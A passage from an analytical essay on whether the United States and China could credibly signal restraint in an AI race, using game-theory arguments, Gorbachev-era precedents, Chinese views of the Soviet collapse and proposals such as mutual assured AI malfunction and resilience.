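2. China sees the payment and either starts a preventive war, which costs each side c, or holds off.
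3. If China holds off, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against China. Using it is worth V to a greedy United States and nothing to a security-seeking one.

Suppose that c is 10 and V is 50, and that China will attack unless the United States pays.

| | Security-seeking United States | Greedy United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, and China holds off | −m | 50 − m |
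| Refuses, and China attacks | −10 | −10 |
| Most it would pay | 10 | 60 |

The security-seeking government gains only the avoidance of a war, so it will accept a sacrifice of at most 10. The greedy government also keeps its chance of dominance, so it will accept up to 60. Demanding a larger sacrifice doesn't help, because the security-seeking government drops out first. This is true for any positive V, since the security-seeking government's limit is c and the greedy government's is V + c. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

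The proof rules out a sacrifice as a signal of sincerity only if it leaves the future advantage intact, as spending a great deal of money would. Gorbachev's withdrawal of river-crossing units was different because it reduced what a later attack could achieve. An American growth cap that let China narrow the gap would similarly make a decisive advantage less likely, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

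If the United States instead faced a penalty only for using its advantage, and that penalty were at least 50, even a greedy government would gain nothing by attacking. China still wouldn't know which type it faced, but it would be safe with either. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that a dominant country could not escape. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

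Patell and Guest therefore consider weapons that could not carry out a first strike. An "active shield" would fire only after detecting an attack, and a simpler version might be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. Another device would shut down important American military assets if it detected an American first strike. Both governments would have reason to try to fool the sensors, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was also building ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest describe all this as far outside current policy.

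### Aims that change with power

Even a government that is sincere today may not be sincere once it has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest work out how much of this type shift problem a rival can tolerate. Suppose China is sure that the United States is peaceful now but sees a probability p that it will have turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If preventive war would cost China c, and an aggressive United States would cost it a larger amount, D, China should hold off only if

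p ≤ c / D.

If American domination would be 20 times as bad for China as war, China can tolerate only a 5% chance that the United States will abandon its restraint. A single presidential election could easily seem riskier than that. Western governments also worried about who might follow Gorbachev, but his successor would have inherited a weak economy and fewer tanks.

Two things make the problem less severe. First, war between nuclear powers could be nearly as bad as domination, which raises the limit on p. If domination were only twice as bad as war, China should hold off at any p up to 50%. Second, China can't be sure that the advantage is coming. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. The overall risk is then 6%, slightly above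 the strict limit of 5%. If American measures cut the 40% chance to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 3%, and China should hold off even if it still had serious doubts.

This is why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough. But they are trying to prevent a war, which is easier than ending a race. A state can decide not to attack its rival and still build AI as fast as it can. The government in the earlier example, which feared a decisive advantage, had to be about 89% sure of its rival's peaceful aims before it would hold back.

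### Would AI bring a decisive advantage?

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. To disarm its rival, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without ever having tested the operation. If the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed only 37% of the time. Fearon goes further and thinks the attacker couldn't even estimate the odds reliably. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't make the attacker safe, since the rival could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

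Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can bid higher. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

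If Fearon is right, the AI rivals have some of the safety that nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev, and can safely show more restraint than they think. But his argument is mainly about national survival. He accepts that AI could help an army seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects countries to respond to better AI with costly and possibly dangerous changes to their nuclear forces.

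Mazarr gives a different reason for doubt in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. He expects very powerful AI to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects rivals to have time to respond, because discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly concludes that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that it might not always succeed.

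These arguments make a sudden loss of independence seem unlikely, at least for a country with well-protected nuclear forces. They are less reassuring about a lead that grows gradually because AI speeds up AI research. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warns that leaders might attack because they expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Who can make the concession

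Gorbachev could announce a cut of 500,000 troops in a speech because the Soviet state owned the army, whereas an American president would need new legal powers or the companies' consent to limit what AI systems private American companies train. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control a powerful system that an American company had built. Such doubts would make an American promise of restraint less believable, but they might also make American AI look less useful as a state weapon.

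Gorbachev and an American president differ less than they seem to in their power to make and keep promises of restraint. Soviet commanders kept much of the equipment from the departing divisions, and scientists went on developing biological weapons throughout Gorbachev's concessions. An American president commands the armed forces, so he can make promises about how the government will use AI without asking the companies. He needs their cooperation only for promises about what they will build. If those promises required an act of Congress, they would take longer to make but would be harder for the next president to cancel.

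China's leaders control their AI industry more directly than Washington controls its own, which puts them closer to Gorbachev's position. They could order a limit more quickly, and lift it just as quickly.

### What restraint costs outside the military

SS-20 missiles had no use except to threaten cities, but an AI data centre can serve a hospital, a bank and an army on the same day. Even honest governments would therefore lose civilian benefits by limiting data centres, so fewer of them will do it. Narrower limits are hard to design. Patell and Guest point out that an AI system barred from designing weapons could still help with research that leads to them, while a ban on all such research would prevent a great deal of useful science.

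AI's many uses also make a concession harder to interpret. Yoder notes that a receiver often can't tell which of the sender's aims explains its behaviour. When Moscow destroyed missiles, American officials could at least be sure the decision concerned military power. If Beijing limited its largest training runs, it might want to reassure Washington, but it might also fear accidents, unemployment or a challenge to the party's control. Even if China sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI, American officials would learn little from this about its intentions toward Taiwan.

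But AI's commercial value also makes limits on it more reassuring. The main objection to treating Gorbachev's troop cuts as evidence of restraint was that his country could no longer afford the troops. A government that limits a profitable industry can't be doing it to save money, so an American limit on AI would largely avoid this objection if the industry remained profitable.

### How quickly trust can grow

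Four years passed between the start of Gorbachev's test moratorium and the American estimate that half the tank divisions he had promised to withdraw had left Eastern Europe. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute cap would allow about 81 times as much effective compute after four years, and would have lost most of its effect before the two sides came to trust each other. Mueller also warns that a country's reputation changes slowly, and that restraint may not improve it much.

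Trust can grow faster than it did in the 1980s. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech in 1963, and Anthropic responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures in twelve days. But those were small steps, and an observer needs time to see whether a government keeps a promise once doing so becomes inconvenient.

A more convincing reply is that military power changes more slowly than AI models do. Fearon notes that putting a new weapon idea into use takes factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller likewise expects armies to need more than a few years to absorb very advanced AI. Two governments might therefore have longer to build trust than the pace of model releases suggests. Cyberattacks are the worrying exception, because the software is itself the weapon and an army can use it almost at once.

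### Other countries and downloadable models

The INF Treaty needed only two governments because they owned all the missiles it covered. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't bind other countries, or anyone who had already downloaded a capable open-weight model. Yoder observes that military restraint can leave a state more exposed to third parties as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. An American government might trust China completely and still refuse to slow AI development because it feared Russia or criminal hackers.

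Open-weight models also show that mechanically checking a step for the features of a believable concession can mislead. Suppose the United States published the weights of its best model. It would give up part of its lead without asking for anything in return, anyone could confirm the step, and nobody could reverse it. But the release would also help terrorists and hostile governments. American officials have an additional reason to doubt that a Chinese company's release is a concession, because according to Mazarr, Chinese experts see open models as a way to win influence over the world's AI networks.

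The danger from third parties could also lead the rivals to cooperate. Fearon worries less about conquest than about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He notes that Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while they were still enemies. Washington and Beijing could cooperate against terrorists in the same way. But each would gain from this even if it had aggressive plans against the other, so their cooperation would be weak evidence of their intentions. Fearon also expects it to be harder than nuclear cooperation, because wide access to AI brings large scientific benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect.

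### Gorbachev as a warning in Beijing

The Lowy Institute's *China's communists guard their future past* reports that every Chinese Communist Party chief since Mao has held Politburo study sessions on the end of the Soviet Union. In December 2012, a month after taking charge, Xi Jinping told party members that "nobody was man enough" to stop Gorbachev, according to *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, by Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues. Even before Xi came to power, the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* had summed up the official lesson as not letting a Gorbachev into power.

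The party has taught this lesson to its officials through films. Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* compares a 2006 documentary with one that officials watched in 2022. The earlier film accused Gorbachev of betraying Marxism but also examined corruption and the Soviet elite's privileges. The later one left out corruption and blamed the collapse mostly on attacks on Soviet history, Western subversion and Gorbachev's treachery. The Diplomat's *The CCP’s Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* (2022) describes a similar shift in official research, from weaknesses in the Soviet system towards Gorbachev's "great betrayal".

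These accounts condemn Gorbachev mainly for weakening the party and its ideology, and his arms cuts play little part in them. A Chinese leader could in principle limit chips or scrap weapons without relaxing censorship or allowing competitive elections. In the 1990s, Chinese scholars studied how military spending had strained communist budgets, which might have supported Gorbachev's decision to cut it. Dimitrov says they no longer do this kind of research.

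Some American officials came to trust Gorbachev largely because of the reforms that Beijing now regards as fatal to the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders could copy the Soviet arms cuts but are very unlikely to copy glasnost, so their concessions would lack one of the features that made his believable. Inspection would also be politically awkward. The 2022 film presented personnel exchanges and the American embassy in Moscow as channels of Western subversion, and officials who watched it might well see foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres the same way.

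Party films may not show what the leadership itself believes. Dimitrov thinks their emphasis on ideology reflects the party's domestic priorities rather than new research, and Sine suggests that the leadership may have changed what it tells junior officials without changing its own view. In January 2021 Xi blamed the Soviet collapse partly on a privileged bureaucracy that had cut itself off from the people. That explanation leaves more room for reform than the ideological one, though not for loosening the party's control.

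Any Chinese official who proposed a large one-sided concession would probably still risk comparison with Gorbachev. The risk is greater because Americans who believe that pressure forced Moscow to give way have reason to answer a Chinese concession with more pressure, and Chinese leaders would expect them to. A Chinese leader who made such a concession anyway would be taking an unusual personal risk, which would make the concession more convincing on Bowen's theory. But since few leaders of any kind would take that risk, Americans should conclude very little from the absence of a concession.

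### Threatening sabotage instead

If neither side is likely to trust the other, threats may seem more realistic. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect them to sabotage its projects, secretly if possible and by attacking its data centres if necessary. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

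The proposal has an advantage over reassurance. If China could reliably stop any American project that threatened it, it wouldn't have to know whether Washington was peaceful. Threats and trust can also coexist, since Gorbachev reassured the West while keeping a large nuclear arsenal.

Mazarr doubts that the threats would work. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that spies could not tell reliably when a project had become dangerous enough to justify a war. A state that got far enough ahead might also be able to block the attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and either might strike because of a mistake. He adds that the nuclear stand-off was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas an AI stand-off would depend on both sides being ready to strike first.

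Mueller's objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a whole industry. Secretly corrupting one training run would be much easier, and might delay a project by months. But a government whose run failed for ordinary reasons might blame its rival. He also notes that China might prefer to let the Americans build the technology and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy what China hoped to steal.

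Even a threat would need some reassurance to work. Yoder repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" is useless unless the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. If Washington expected China to sabotage American data centres even after a slowdown, the threat would give it no reason to slow down.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would add better intelligence and continued investment, so that neither fell far behind. Most important, each country would protect its data centres, power grids and other essential systems well enough to survive an attack and retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

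A promise not to attack would be weak evidence by itself, since a greedy state could sign it and wait. It would also sound less sincere if Washington followed CNAS's advice to run exercises on how it might stop China from developing human-level AI. Resilience requires much less trust, because a well-protected power grid is useful whatever the rival intends. But Mazarr's methods include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would also hide them from inspectors. Two countries that wanted both resilience and verified limits would do better to strengthen data centres they had already declared.
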